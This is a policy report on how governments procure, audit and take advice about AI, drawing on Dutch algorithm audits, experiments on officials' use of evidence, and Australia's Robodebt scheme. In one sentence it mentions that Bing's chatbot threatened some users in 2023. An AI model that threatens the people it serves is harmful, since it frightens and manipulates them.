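CEPA also wants governments to test AI in controlled conditions before using it widely. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 officials for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But an evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade did not find robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. A trial that asked only whether staff liked the tool or felt faster would have missed this. Trials of systems that make decisions about the public also need to measure effects such as the number of wrong refusals.

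A government has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract, so CEPA recommends writing ethical and transparency requirements into the rules for buying AI. Chile's purchasing agency has issued guidelines that set requirements on transparency, fairness and data protection for systems such as predictive models and software that allocates benefits, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*. But the UN human rights office considers public procurement a major gap because purchasing rules often lack strong standards on human rights and accountability, according to CADE Project's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. Public Services International adds that companies with early contracts gain access to more and more public data and get long maintenance contracts that make them hard to replace.

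Governments that want to disclose their use of algorithms have many examples to copy. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), now part of the OECD, mapped 83 public registers of government algorithms. A companion report in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) studied registers covering Chile, the EU and the United Kingdom. A Chilean university runs the register for Chile, so a country can have a register before its government creates one. But a university has to rely on what public bodies choose to reveal, and an entry in any register shows only that a system exists and what its owner says about it.

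Disclosure helps people most when they can act on what they learn. CEPA recommends telling people when they are dealing with AI, explaining its decisions and giving them a way to challenge the result. Canada's directive also requires departments to tell people what recourse they have. The BOSCO dispute lasted seven years, which suggests that going to court is a poor substitute for a quick internal review. If someone alleged discrimination, Public Services International would require the owner of the source code to prove that the system had not discriminated. This resembles the methyl bromide rules, which required governments that wanted an exemption to justify it. Shifting the burden of proof would help claimants who cannot inspect the code, but a small public office that had bought its software might struggle to defend a system it could not inspect either.

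### How an auditor examines an algorithm

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest external auditor of government. According to UN DESA's *World Public Sector Report 2025* (2025), its main task is to check that public accounts are legal and accurate, that officials follow the rules, and that government programmes work. These auditors already have experience reading contracts and the legal power to demand records, which makes them a natural choice for checking public-sector AI.

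The Netherlands Court of Audit published one of the clearest examples in 2022. It examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used, some simple and some complex. They included a police system for predicting where crime would happen and a system for checking the quality of passport photographs. The auditors had published their list of requirements the year before. It has four parts, with ethical questions running through all of them:

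- Governance: whether the public body has defined the algorithm's purpose and agreed who is responsible for what.
- Model and data: whether the data suit the task, and whether anyone checks the results for errors and bias.
- Privacy: whether the body may use the personal data involved and has assessed the consequences.
- Computer controls: who can log in or change the system, and whether anyone records the changes.

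Six of the nine algorithms failed at least one basic requirement. The police did not check their crime predictions for bias. The office in charge of identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged photographs correctly. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced developing and running their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what.

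The last of these failures is purely administrative. An auditor can find it by reading a contract and interviewing two or three people, without knowing how the algorithm works. Even an audit office with no data scientists would therefore catch serious problems by asking a short set of questions about purpose, responsibility and contracts.

The auditors chose the nine algorithms for their relevance to citizens and businesses, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. The method also suits a system with one defined task better than a general chatbot, which staff may use for hundreds of purposes and the supplier may update every few weeks. An auditor of a chatbot would probably have to examine how the office controls its use and repeatedly test samples of its answers.

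#### Did the auditors do what the Council asked?

The resolution encouraged INTOSAI to write guidelines for auditors' own use of AI, help less advanced audit offices to build AI tools, and develop common approaches to auditing governments' AI. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had already written a joint guide to auditing machine learning in 2020, five years before the resolution.

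INTOSAI's world congress discussed AI a few months after the resolution. Du's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing* suggests that delegates concentrated on how auditors can use AI themselves. This is easier than auditing the AI that governments use, and using AI to find suspicious invoices does not teach an auditor how to check whether a welfare algorithm treats people fairly.

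Europe also made progress on auditing governments' AI. In March, EUROSAI, the European association of audit institutions, published its *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). Under Israel's leadership, twelve national audit offices, including those of France, Italy, Poland, Albania and North Macedonia, examined how well governments had prepared for AI, from national strategies to individual projects. Joint audits take a long time to plan, so this one may well have begun before the Council acted. It is better evidence that auditors want common approaches than that they follow UN resolutions.

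A joint climate audit shows the scale such cooperation could reach. INTOSAI's development arm, IDI, supported 287 auditors from the audit institutions of 54 countries and territories in examining how governments were adapting to climate change. According to IDI's *Work Stream Annual Report 2025* (2026), 41 of the institutions had issued reports, which IDI and its partners used for a global publication. IDI also supported audits of technology and AI in 2025. If it organised a joint AI audit on the same scale, small audit offices could share specialists and compare results.

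Even then, audits would have limits. Salem warned that where governments lack talent and capacity, audits can become superficial and make a badly governed system look respectable. National auditors usually review a system only after it is in use, and in most countries they can only recommend that an office fix or abandon it. Their audits therefore cannot replace testing before launch or an official with the authority to switch the system off.

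### CEPA beside the OECD and the Institute of Administrative Sciences

The OECD gives governments advice similar to CEPA's but has far more people to prepare it. Rolf Alter, a CEPA member who used to direct the OECD's work on public governance, built a team of more than 200 staff there. CEPA's members have other commitments, and its UN secretariat is small.

This difference affects what each body can produce. The OECD can send staff to study one region in detail, as it did for *Efforts to develop a responsible, trustworthy and human-centric approach*, a chapter on how governments in Latin America and the Caribbean put AI principles into effect. Officials can learn from the chapter what neighbouring countries tried, while CEPA's report on AI names no country.

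CEPA's advantage is that it advises the UN Economic and Social Council, which includes governments from every region, whereas the OECD's members are mostly rich countries. An official in a country outside the OECD can cite a UN resolution that the Council adopted without a vote, and nobody can dismiss it as advice from an organization the country doesn't belong to. The OECD's work is more useful for practical detail.

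The International Institute of Administrative Sciences, a Brussels-based association of scholars and practitioners, has no comparable way to influence government decisions. It took part in CEPA's 2025 session as an observer, but its written statement was about the public-sector workforce (Pereira, 2025, *IIAS Expands Global Partnerships and Contributions at the 24th UN CEPA Session*). Such associations can still train officials and study how public bodies govern AI in practice rather than what their guidelines require, as Salem wanted schools of government to do.

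### Is the advice too general?

Much of CEPA's advice on AI is hard to dispute or to check. It recommends "smart procurement rules" and a "robust governance structure", but a minister could claim to have both after changing very little. No one is required to report back. The Council's requests to INTOSAI are not binding, and INTOSAI cannot give orders to its members, whose value depends on their independence.

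No one knows how many governments have adopted the 12 measures, or whether those that did make fewer wrong decisions. The committee has recognised the wider problem of how to measure its principles of effective governance. It had an item on this at its session of 13–17 April 2026, almost eight years after the Council endorsed the principles. According to IISD, a paper for the session by committee member Alina Mungiu-Pippidi proposed indicators that would allow comparisons between countries and over time.

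AI was on the agenda again at the same session, but it shared an item with science, foresight, systems thinking and risk analysis, according to ECOSOC's *Dates and provisional agenda of the twenty-fifth session* (2025). UN (2026) announced that the committee would also adopt a new draft resolution for the Council. Combining AI with four other subjects in one item makes it harder to give specific advice on any of them. UN DESA's *Institutionalizing Foresight* (2026), a policy brief from the UN department that supports the committee, is more specific, considering where a government should place its foresight staff, whom they should report to and what procedures they should follow. Advice on AI supervisors could benefit from the same detail.

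The best argument for general principles is that the committee advises states with very different capacities. Canada's questionnaire would be of little use to a ministry without the staff to complete it. Salem also reported that some countries deliberately give up safeguards because they think safeguards slow their attempts to catch up with the leaders in AI, and that there is "no playbook yet on what works in which context". A detailed UN standard might be too demanding for those governments and too weak for others. States would also take longer to agree on it, and the Council removed even a general paragraph in 2025.

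This justifies general principles, but the committee could add to them without setting the same standard for every government. It could describe a minimum that nearly any government can meet: a list of the AI systems in use, a named official responsible for each one, and a clause in every contract that gives the national auditor access. Governments with more staff could add impact assessments and independent tests. An outsider can check whether a list or a contract clause exists, so this minimum would be much easier to measure than a "robust governance structure".

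### No formal link to the UN AI Panel

CEPA and the UN AI Panel have no formal link in their mandates. CEPA advises the Economic and Social Council, while the Panel answers to the General Assembly, which created it four weeks after the Council adopted resolution 2025/31. The resolution does not mention the Panel. Helen Margetts connects CEPA with the separate International AI Safety Report, but she advises the report as an individual.

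CEPA and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nevertheless cover some of the same subjects. The Panel says its first report has a chapter on management, governance and reliability. The Panel found little evidence about which ways of governing AI work, and CEPA recommends a dozen without providing much evidence that they work. National audits could supply some of this evidence, because they record which safeguards public bodies had and what went wrong without them. The Panel can cite published audits without a new mandate, and some of CEPA's members know which audit offices have done them.

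## Why officials use some advice and ignore the rest

Nobody knows how many governments act on the advice they receive about AI. But researchers have run experiments on how officials and politicians treat evidence on subjects other than AI, such as late taxes, minimum wages and schools. Any conclusions about AI advice drawn from the experiments described here are therefore inferences.

### Brazilian mayors and the reminder letter

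The most direct test took place in Brazil, where mayors have wide control over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities that held a training convention for mayors in late 2016, shortly before their four-year terms began. The researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers. Trials elsewhere had found that more people pay on time when they receive a simple letter that gives the deadline and mentions fines.

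Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of the uninvited municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 20 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation itself raised the use of reminders by roughly 4 points.

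Tax officials in the municipalities whose mayors attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, although the officials had not attended themselves. The mayors had taken home a short printed brief, which may have helped.

This is encouraging for anyone who writes advice, but the conditions were unusually good. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, the mayors trusted the host, and they heard the research while planning their term. Hjort and colleagues also could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked as well. Following advice on AI often takes more than sending a letter. Governments might adopt a clause in purchasing contracts in the same way, but they probably would not create a new regulator that way.

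In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then give up some of their lottery tickets to learn what a real study had found. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most moved their estimates towards the study's result, but about a quarter did not change them.

The officials gave larger studies more weight, but probably not enough. Under the standard rule for combining evidence, and with some simplifying assumptions, the weight a reader gives a study relative to their earlier opinion should grow in proportion to its sample size. A Colombian study had 10.9 times the sample of a Jamaican one, but officials gave it only 1.8 times the relative weight. If a report on AI discusses a large trial and a single laboratory test on the same page, readers may treat the two as more equal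 than they are unless the report grades the evidence.

### Improvements that American cities dropped

A government can pay for research, get a good result and still not use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve letters, emails and similar messages. The cities had chosen the topics, helped to design the messages and cleared the legal obstacles in advance. On average, the new messages raised the rate of the behaviour the city wanted, such as paying a bill on time, by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 15%.

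The cities kept using the improved message in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference:

| Trial | Share of cities that kept the new message |
|---|---|
| Result pointed the wrong way | 25% |
| Positive result, not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant result | 30% |
| City had never sent such a message before the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |
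| City already sent a message, and the trial improved it | 67% (14 of 21) |

The largest difference by far is between new and existing messages, in the last two rows. Researchers and staff of similar teams had predicted a gap of 11 points, but it was 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every month, someone is responsible for sending it, and changing the wording takes an afternoon. A new letter needs staff, a budget and a place in the schedule, and after the trial nobody was responsible for arranging these. The researchers did not assign cities to new or existing messages at random, so an unmeasured difference could explain the gap. But the gap was about as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and it appeared within individual cities as well as between them.

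City employees thought it would help most if their leaders made the change a priority. They ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful options. An expert panel whose findings go unused may therefore gain little by making its next report more rigorous.

Advice on AI will probably last longer if officials can build it into something they already do. A ministry that wants to know how a supplier tested its model could add three questions to its standard tender form. It could also create a new AI review board, which might do the job better, but additions like that tend to disappear once the people who set them up move on.

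### Reading numbers through opinions

Some advice fails because its readers misunderstand it. Suppose that poor people's incomes rose in 200 districts that increased the minimum wage and fell in 100. Among districts that did not increase it, incomes rose in 80 and fell in 20. A hurried reader might compare 200 with 80 and conclude that the increase helped. But incomes rose in only 67% of the districts that increased the wage, compared with 80% of the others.

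Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, included a table of results in a survey of 2,878 staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. Some staff saw the numbers as results for a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers as results for a minimum wage. In the skin-cream group, 65% read the table correctly, but only 45% did in the minimum-wage group, which is worse than guessing.

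Opinions explain part of the 20-point gap between the two subjects. Staff with extreme views on income inequality were 6 to 7 points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the minimum-wage table correctly when it contradicted them. That difference is much smaller than the gap, so the minimum-wage question was probably harder for other reasons too. A third of staff misread even the table on skin cream, a subject on which few people have strong opinions. Staff with economics degrees did better on both tables.

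The same staff also reacted strongly to wording. They chose between two treatments for a disease, one with a certain result and one a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the survey described the results as lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, but when it described them as deaths, 65% did. A minister might well approve an AI system described as handling 95% of benefit claims correctly, but refuse the same system if it were described as mishandling one claim in 20.

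Discussion may help with the first problem. At a staff retreat, 81 economists answered alone in the morning, and most answered again in pairs in the afternoon. The pairs were 12% more accurate about the table, though they may have benefited from a second try. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording.

Elected politicians show a similar pattern. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al.) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. In one, the politicians compared two schools using raw numbers on parents' satisfaction, which was 84% at one school and 75% at the other. About three-quarters identified the better school when the labels were neutral, but when the schools were labelled "public" and "private", the answers depended on what each politician thought of private provision. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% of politicians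 answered correctly when the numbers suited their views, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the numbers contradicted most.

Adding evidence did not solve this. In another experiment, on injury rehabilitation, the gap between politicians who liked the answer and those who disliked it grew from 28 to 50 points as the number of statistics rose from one to five. Most of the increase came from politicians who liked the answer getting better at finding it, and the result was statistically weaker in one version of the test. Still, there was no sign that more statistics would persuade those who disliked the answer.

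Christensen and Moynihan asked people to justify how they had interpreted the information. This reduced bias among the public, but politicians were more resistant to its effect. The researchers tentatively attribute the difference to the job of being a politician, rather than to the kind of person who becomes one.

The mayors in Brazil showed no such bias on average, perhaps because programmes for young children divide politicians less than private schools do. Advice on AI probably covers both more and less divisive subjects. Few ministers have long-held opinions about how to measure a model's error rate, but many have them about regulating business or relying on foreign companies. Experts can at least give rates instead of raw counts and state the main comparison in words, so that officials don't have to work it out.

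### Robodebt: five years of unwelcome advice

Unlike the officials in these experiments, who had nothing to lose by reading the evidence correctly, officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had a good deal to lose. The scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported to the benefits office with what their employers had reported to the tax office. It used simple automation with no machine learning, and its central step was a division that anyone could do on paper.

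The Department of Human Services paid benefits and built the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy.

#### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

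In a hypothetical example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She can earn $200 a fortnight without losing any benefit, but loses 50 cents of it for each dollar above that.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received each fortnight | None | $500 |
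| What the software assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She earned 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 in the year, which averages $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. If she had earned that amount every fortnight, her benefit should have been lower by half of ($1,000 − $200), or $400 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $5,200 over 13 fortnights, although she owed nothing. A 10% penalty, which the real scheme often added, brings the demand to $5,720.

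The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes a similar real case, in which a person worked full time for six months and then became a student. Averaging gives the right answer only if someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the government's data, found that almost no recipients who earned money had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

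People could correct the figure with old payslips, but the scheme went back about five years and the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Others correctly confirmed their yearly total online, without any warning that the software would then average it.

#### The warnings and what happened to them

The royal commission that later investigated the scheme traced what happened to each warning. The following sequence comes from its overview, available in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), and from *Crude, cruel and unlawful* in the legal magazine LSJ.

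| Date | Advice or warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers in the policy department advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal goes ahead |
| February 2015 | A briefing tells two ministers that the law would have to change | The Cabinet proposal states that no new law is necessary |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people respond to letters | The scheme expands without a proper evaluation |
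| December 2016 | The main association of welfare charities explains to a minister why averaging produces wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme in the media |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members cancel debts because an average cannot prove a debt | The payments department corrects those cases and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors conclude in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody has the draft completed |
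| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averages alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops relying on them in November |

The decisive failure came early, in the proposal to Cabinet. On 20 February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that officials should develop the idea and work on the necessary change in the law. By 3 March they had a draft proposal that left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March, 33 days after the minister's signature, but its members could hardly weigh legal advice about a method that the proposal did not mention.

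SBS reported from the inquiry that the policy department did not pass on its legal advice. But the payments department knew the main conclusion, because its own officials wrote the February briefing.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017. Officials in the policy department first gave him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which accepted averaging "as a last resort" without citing any law or court case. When he pressed for earlier advice, they gave him the 2014 opinion with a false account of how the scheme had changed since then. Partly misled, he reported in April that the scheme followed the law, and ministers and officials cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

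Officials did take some expert advice. They drew on "behavioural insights", the kind of research behind the American trials, when they left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The government also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to improve the scheme, but never took delivery of its critical report.

#### What it cost, and who paid

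Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand. From September 2016, the scheme sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed online. Families received demands at Christmas, debt collectors pursued people who had never seen a letter, and the media reported the suicide of a young man.

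The government eventually repaid 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off another $1.75 billion. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis, and criticised how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

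The expected savings help explain why officials ignored good advice. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Following the 2014 advice would have meant giving up much of that money or asking parliament to change the law for past years, which the opposition would have fought. Ministers and senior officials would have faced those consequences at once, while the harm from ignoring the advice fell almost entirely on welfare recipients for several years.

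Consequences for individuals came very late. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute either. It found that the other four, including Morrison, who later became prime minister, had not acted corruptly.

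#### Making advice harder to lose

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would make advice harder to ignore. It said that Cabinet ministers should receive legal advice on whether a proposal needs a new law along with the proposal itself, and that a department that receives draft legal advice should have it completed within three months or record why not. It also said that departments should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the tribunal should publish its important decisions on benefits. For automated decisions in general, the commission wanted a clear way to appeal, rules that outside experts can inspect, and a body with the power to audit the systems.

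The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The one it left out appears to be an unnumbered proposal, at the end of the royal commission's list, to stop keeping documents secret merely because they are Cabinet documents. This omission is unfortunate because, with such a rule, outsiders could have compared the Cabinet proposal with the legal advice years earlier. The anti-corruption commission saw no need for further recommendations because the changes to budget procedure and to dealings with the Ombudsman were already in place.

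#### What carries over to AI

Robodebt is good evidence of how an administration can treat warnings about any automated system, though it is weak evidence about the dangers of advanced AI. The software did what its designers wanted, so testing it against its specification would have found some bugs but missed the main fault. A lawyer found that fault by comparing the plan with the law before anyone had built the system.

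The scheme also treated silence as agreement, so the software raised a debt if a person did not reply. An office that uses AI to flag suspicious claims would repeat the mistake if it stopped a payment whenever someone failed to answer a letter, however accurate the model was.

Machine learning could have made the fault harder to see. A model trained on millions of pay records might have guessed each person's fortnightly income better than simple averaging did, producing fewer absurd debts and probably fewer complaints. But its guesses would still not have been evidence of what a particular person earned, and nobody could have exposed the fault by hand using a few payslips.

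Experts on AI have a harder job than Australia's lawyers did in one respect. The lawyers could point to the words of a statute, whereas much of the advice on AI is uncertain, and a department that dislikes one expert's opinion can find another expert who sincerely disagrees. The 2017 legal opinion shows how useful even a poor second opinion can be to a department. A rule requiring departments to attach every opinion to a proposal would therefore be at least as valuable for AI as for law.

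### Who in government can read technical advice

Australia's officials had competent advice and did not use it. Many other governments lack expertise, as the UN AI Panel described, and could not judge a technical finding about AI even if they wanted to act on it. Only one African country, Kenya, belonged to the network of AI safety institutes when it began.

A government that cannot test advanced models still needs people who understand testing. For example, a health ministry buying a diagnostic tool has to ask which patients the developer tested it on, whether they resemble the ministry's own, and how often the tool missed the disease. It then has to run the tool on a few hundred local cases and compare the results with doctors' findings. This takes a statistician and some clinical help, but not a supercomputer or access to the inside of the model.

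Such people can work in different places. A science adviser works closely with a minister and can explain a finding when it is needed. Most British ministries have one, often an academic who serves for a few years. But one adviser cannot read every contract in a ministry, and probably hears about a purchase only after it has become a problem.

A central AI unit can pool scarce specialists so that each department doesn't have to hire its own. Its weakness, seen in the American trials, is that it can design a good checking procedure but relies on departments to keep using it after the specialists move to the next project. It would help if the unit changed the forms that purchasing officers already fill in and left a trained person in each department.

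Administrative skill also matters. In *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Podger drew on nearly four decades in the Australian public service and later academic work on public administration. The report examined officials' grasp of social security law, their administrative experience, their project management, and how well the two departments communicated. The royal commission proposed an internal training college for the benefits agency, proper consultation of front-line staff, and periods of front-line work for senior managers. Front-line staff knew that recipients were struggling with the online system because the staff had trouble with it themselves.

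### Permanent staff, secondments and shared teams

A government short of expertise can hire people, borrow them, pay a firm or share a team with other governments, but each choice makes it dependent on somebody.

| Source of expertise | Main advantage | Whom the government depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | They know the law and the routines, and they stay | A few people who are hard to replace, and who themselves depend on their superiors |
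| Secondments | Current technical knowledge, quickly | The employer to whom the expert will return |
| Consultants and outside lawyers | Specialist help for a single task | Firms that want the next contract |
| Shared international team | Skills that no small country could afford alone | The governments and donors that pay for the team and set its priorities |

Permanent staff are probably the best protection against useful advice being forgotten. In the American trials, cities kept using the improved message in 33% of cases where the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and in 19% where that employee had left. The difference may have other causes, since well-run cities are probably more likely both to retain staff and to keep using good ideas.

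But permanent staff can also come under pressure from the people who promote them. Lawyers in Australia's policy department gave sound advice in 2014, but a lawyer in the same department gave the unsound opinion of 2017. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the royal commission found that pressure on that lawyer had influenced the opinion. As part of its remedy, the royal commission proposed strengthening the lawyers' ties outside the department, for instance by putting the head of the government's central legal service on the panel that chooses each department's chief lawyer.

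Secondments suit a field that changes every few months. A 1970 US law lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofit organisations, normally for up to two years. But many of the people with the most recent experience of advanced AI work for the companies that governments want to check. A seconded engineer could explain how developers test their models, but should not judge the products of their former employer or its direct competitors. Two years is also short, and the ministry loses the engineer's expertise afterwards unless the engineer has written down their methods or trained a colleague.

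Clients largely control what happens to advice from outside firms. The Australian solicitors reached the right conclusion in 2018, but their advice remained a draft because the client did not ask for a final version. Much the same happened to the consultants' critical report. Hiring independent experts gives little protection if a department can see their conclusions before deciding whether the work officially exists. Contracts could address this by setting a delivery date and requiring that a copy be sent to the national auditor.

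A shared team is probably the only realistic way for most countries to get advanced models tested. Food safety already works this way, since a small country can adopt the Codex limits without its own toxicology laboratory. The safety institutes' joint tests in ten languages are a step toward shared testing. A regional team could go further and test the few models its members' ministries buy, in the languages their citizens speak.

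The team's members would still depend on whoever pays. A team funded by one rich government may study the risks that government worries about, and a company that lends the team computing power gains some influence over it. Several modest contributions would be safer than one large one, and the members should choose the tests by a published procedure. The team would also know little about each country's benefit rules, contracts or courts, so it could not tell a minister whether a given use of AI was lawful.

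A country that can afford only a few specialists can sensibly share testing with other countries and interpret the results itself. One specialist in the purchasing office and another with the national auditor could do more than a small laboratory trying to keep up with the leading developers. They would need permanent posts and the right to put their advice on the record, even when their minister does not want it.

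## What experts cannot decide for elected authorities

A minister who has read honest and competent advice still has to choose what to do. The argument that science alone cannot make this choice has three premises:

1. Experts can estimate what will probably happen under each option.
2. Choosing between the options also requires a view of how good or bad the results would be, and for whom.
3. An estimate of what will happen does not include that view.

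If all three are true, no expert finding determines a policy by itself. Showing that elected authorities should supply the missing view requires a separate argument.

### A worked example

Suppose a health ministry can release an AI system now or test it for another year. The delay would cause a loss *C*, because patients would wait longer for treatment. Releasing the system now carries a probability *p* of a serious failure, which would cause a loss *L*. The expected loss from releasing it now is *p* × *L*, so the delay is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

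Let *C* be 20 million euros. One minister counts compensation, patients' distress and lost trust in hospitals, and puts *L* at 1,000 million. A second minister expects the same failure but counts only the compensation, and puts *L* at 400 million. A third gives distress much more weight and puts *L* at 3,000 million. The experts report that *p* is between 1% and 5%.

| Loss *L* (millions) | Threshold *C*/*L* | Expected loss if *p* is 1% | Expected loss if *p* is 5% | Best choice |
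|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 4 | 20 | Release (a tie at 5%) |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10 | 50 | Depends on *p* |
| 3,000 | 0.67% | 30 | 150 | Delay |

The experts cannot settle the matter with their range, because the ministers disagree about how to weigh the loss. Better estimates within that range would help only the minister who puts the loss, *L*, at 1,000 million. That minister might take the midpoint of 3% and choose to delay, but using the midpoint instead of the worst case is itself a decision about how cautious to be.

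The model assumes that a year of testing would remove the risk entirely. If a 1% risk remained afterwards, the minister with the 2% threshold should delay only if *p* were above 3%. The model also treats a 2% chance of losing 1,000 million as no worse than a certain loss of 20 million, whereas many people buy insurance because they consider the uncertain large loss worse. It leaves out who bears the costs, whether the harm is reversible, and intermediate options such as a release in two hospitals. Some people would also refuse to trade certain rights for any sum. Adding most of these considerations to the model would give the ministers more to disagree about.

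### Where the premises are weakest

When everyone wants the same thing, the facts come close to settling the choice. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke imagines people who learn that a tornado is approaching. They all want to survive, so they need to know only where it is heading. He contrasts this with abortion, where people can agree on every medical fact and still want opposite laws. A ministry choosing between two translation tools faces a choice like the tornado case if one tool is cheaper, more accurate and more secure. A government deciding whether to restrict advanced models is much closer to the abortion case.

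Researchers can measure what people value, for instance by asking how much they would pay to avoid a risk. Such studies are useful, but someone still has to decide whether a rich person's willingness to pay should count for more than a poor person's, and how much weight to give people who are not yet born.

When Guterres introduced the UN AI Panel's report in July 2026, he drew one lesson from it, that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if the technology keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. He then told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The lesson is a forecast, but the instruction also depends on the judgment that having a say outweighs any drawbacks of early rules. Many governments may share that judgment, but the Panel's evidence cannot establish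 it.

### The evidence dilemma

The worked example assumed that experts could give a range. For many AI risks they cannot yet, which leaves governments with the evidence dilemma of acting too early or too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the International AI Safety Report that a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work.

AI makes the dilemma worse because the systems change while researchers study them. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said at the launch of the UN AI Panel's report that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, and that the systems improve in the meantime. He advised governments to choose policies that would work in several plausible futures, including one in which progress stalls and one in which AI speeds up AI research.

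Gathering evidence before deciding can still be worthwhile. Suppose the ministry could run a quick study to show whether *p* is 1% or 5%, with both equally likely. Without the study, the minister who puts *L* at 1,000 million would delay, at a cost of 20 million. With it, the minister would release the system if *p* were 1%, for an expected loss of 10 million, and delay if it were 5%, at a cost of 20 million. The study would therefore reduce the average loss from 20 million to 15 million, so it is worth up to 5 million.

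The same study is worth nothing to the minister who puts *L* at 400 million, because no result would make delay the better choice. How much evidence a government should seek therefore depends partly on its values.

### How much proof should come before regulation?

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Several American politicians made similar arguments that year against a California bill on advanced models, which the governor vetoed.

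Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to study. Researchers can easily count a model's openly offensive statements, but not the subtler bias that remains after its developer has trained those statements away. A record of past safety also reveals little about a failure that has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before it was destroyed on its tenth.

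Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. The article they were answering had 17 authors, five of whom had business ties that it did not list. Those unlisted ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it.

Some researchers distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process regulation produces evidence.

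The worked example partly supports this. Suppose a reporting rule costs only 1 million and reduces the expected loss by a tenth. With *L* at 1,000 million, the rule is worthwhile if *p* is above 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%, which is the bottom of the experts' range. A government could adopt the rule while still debating whether to delay the system.

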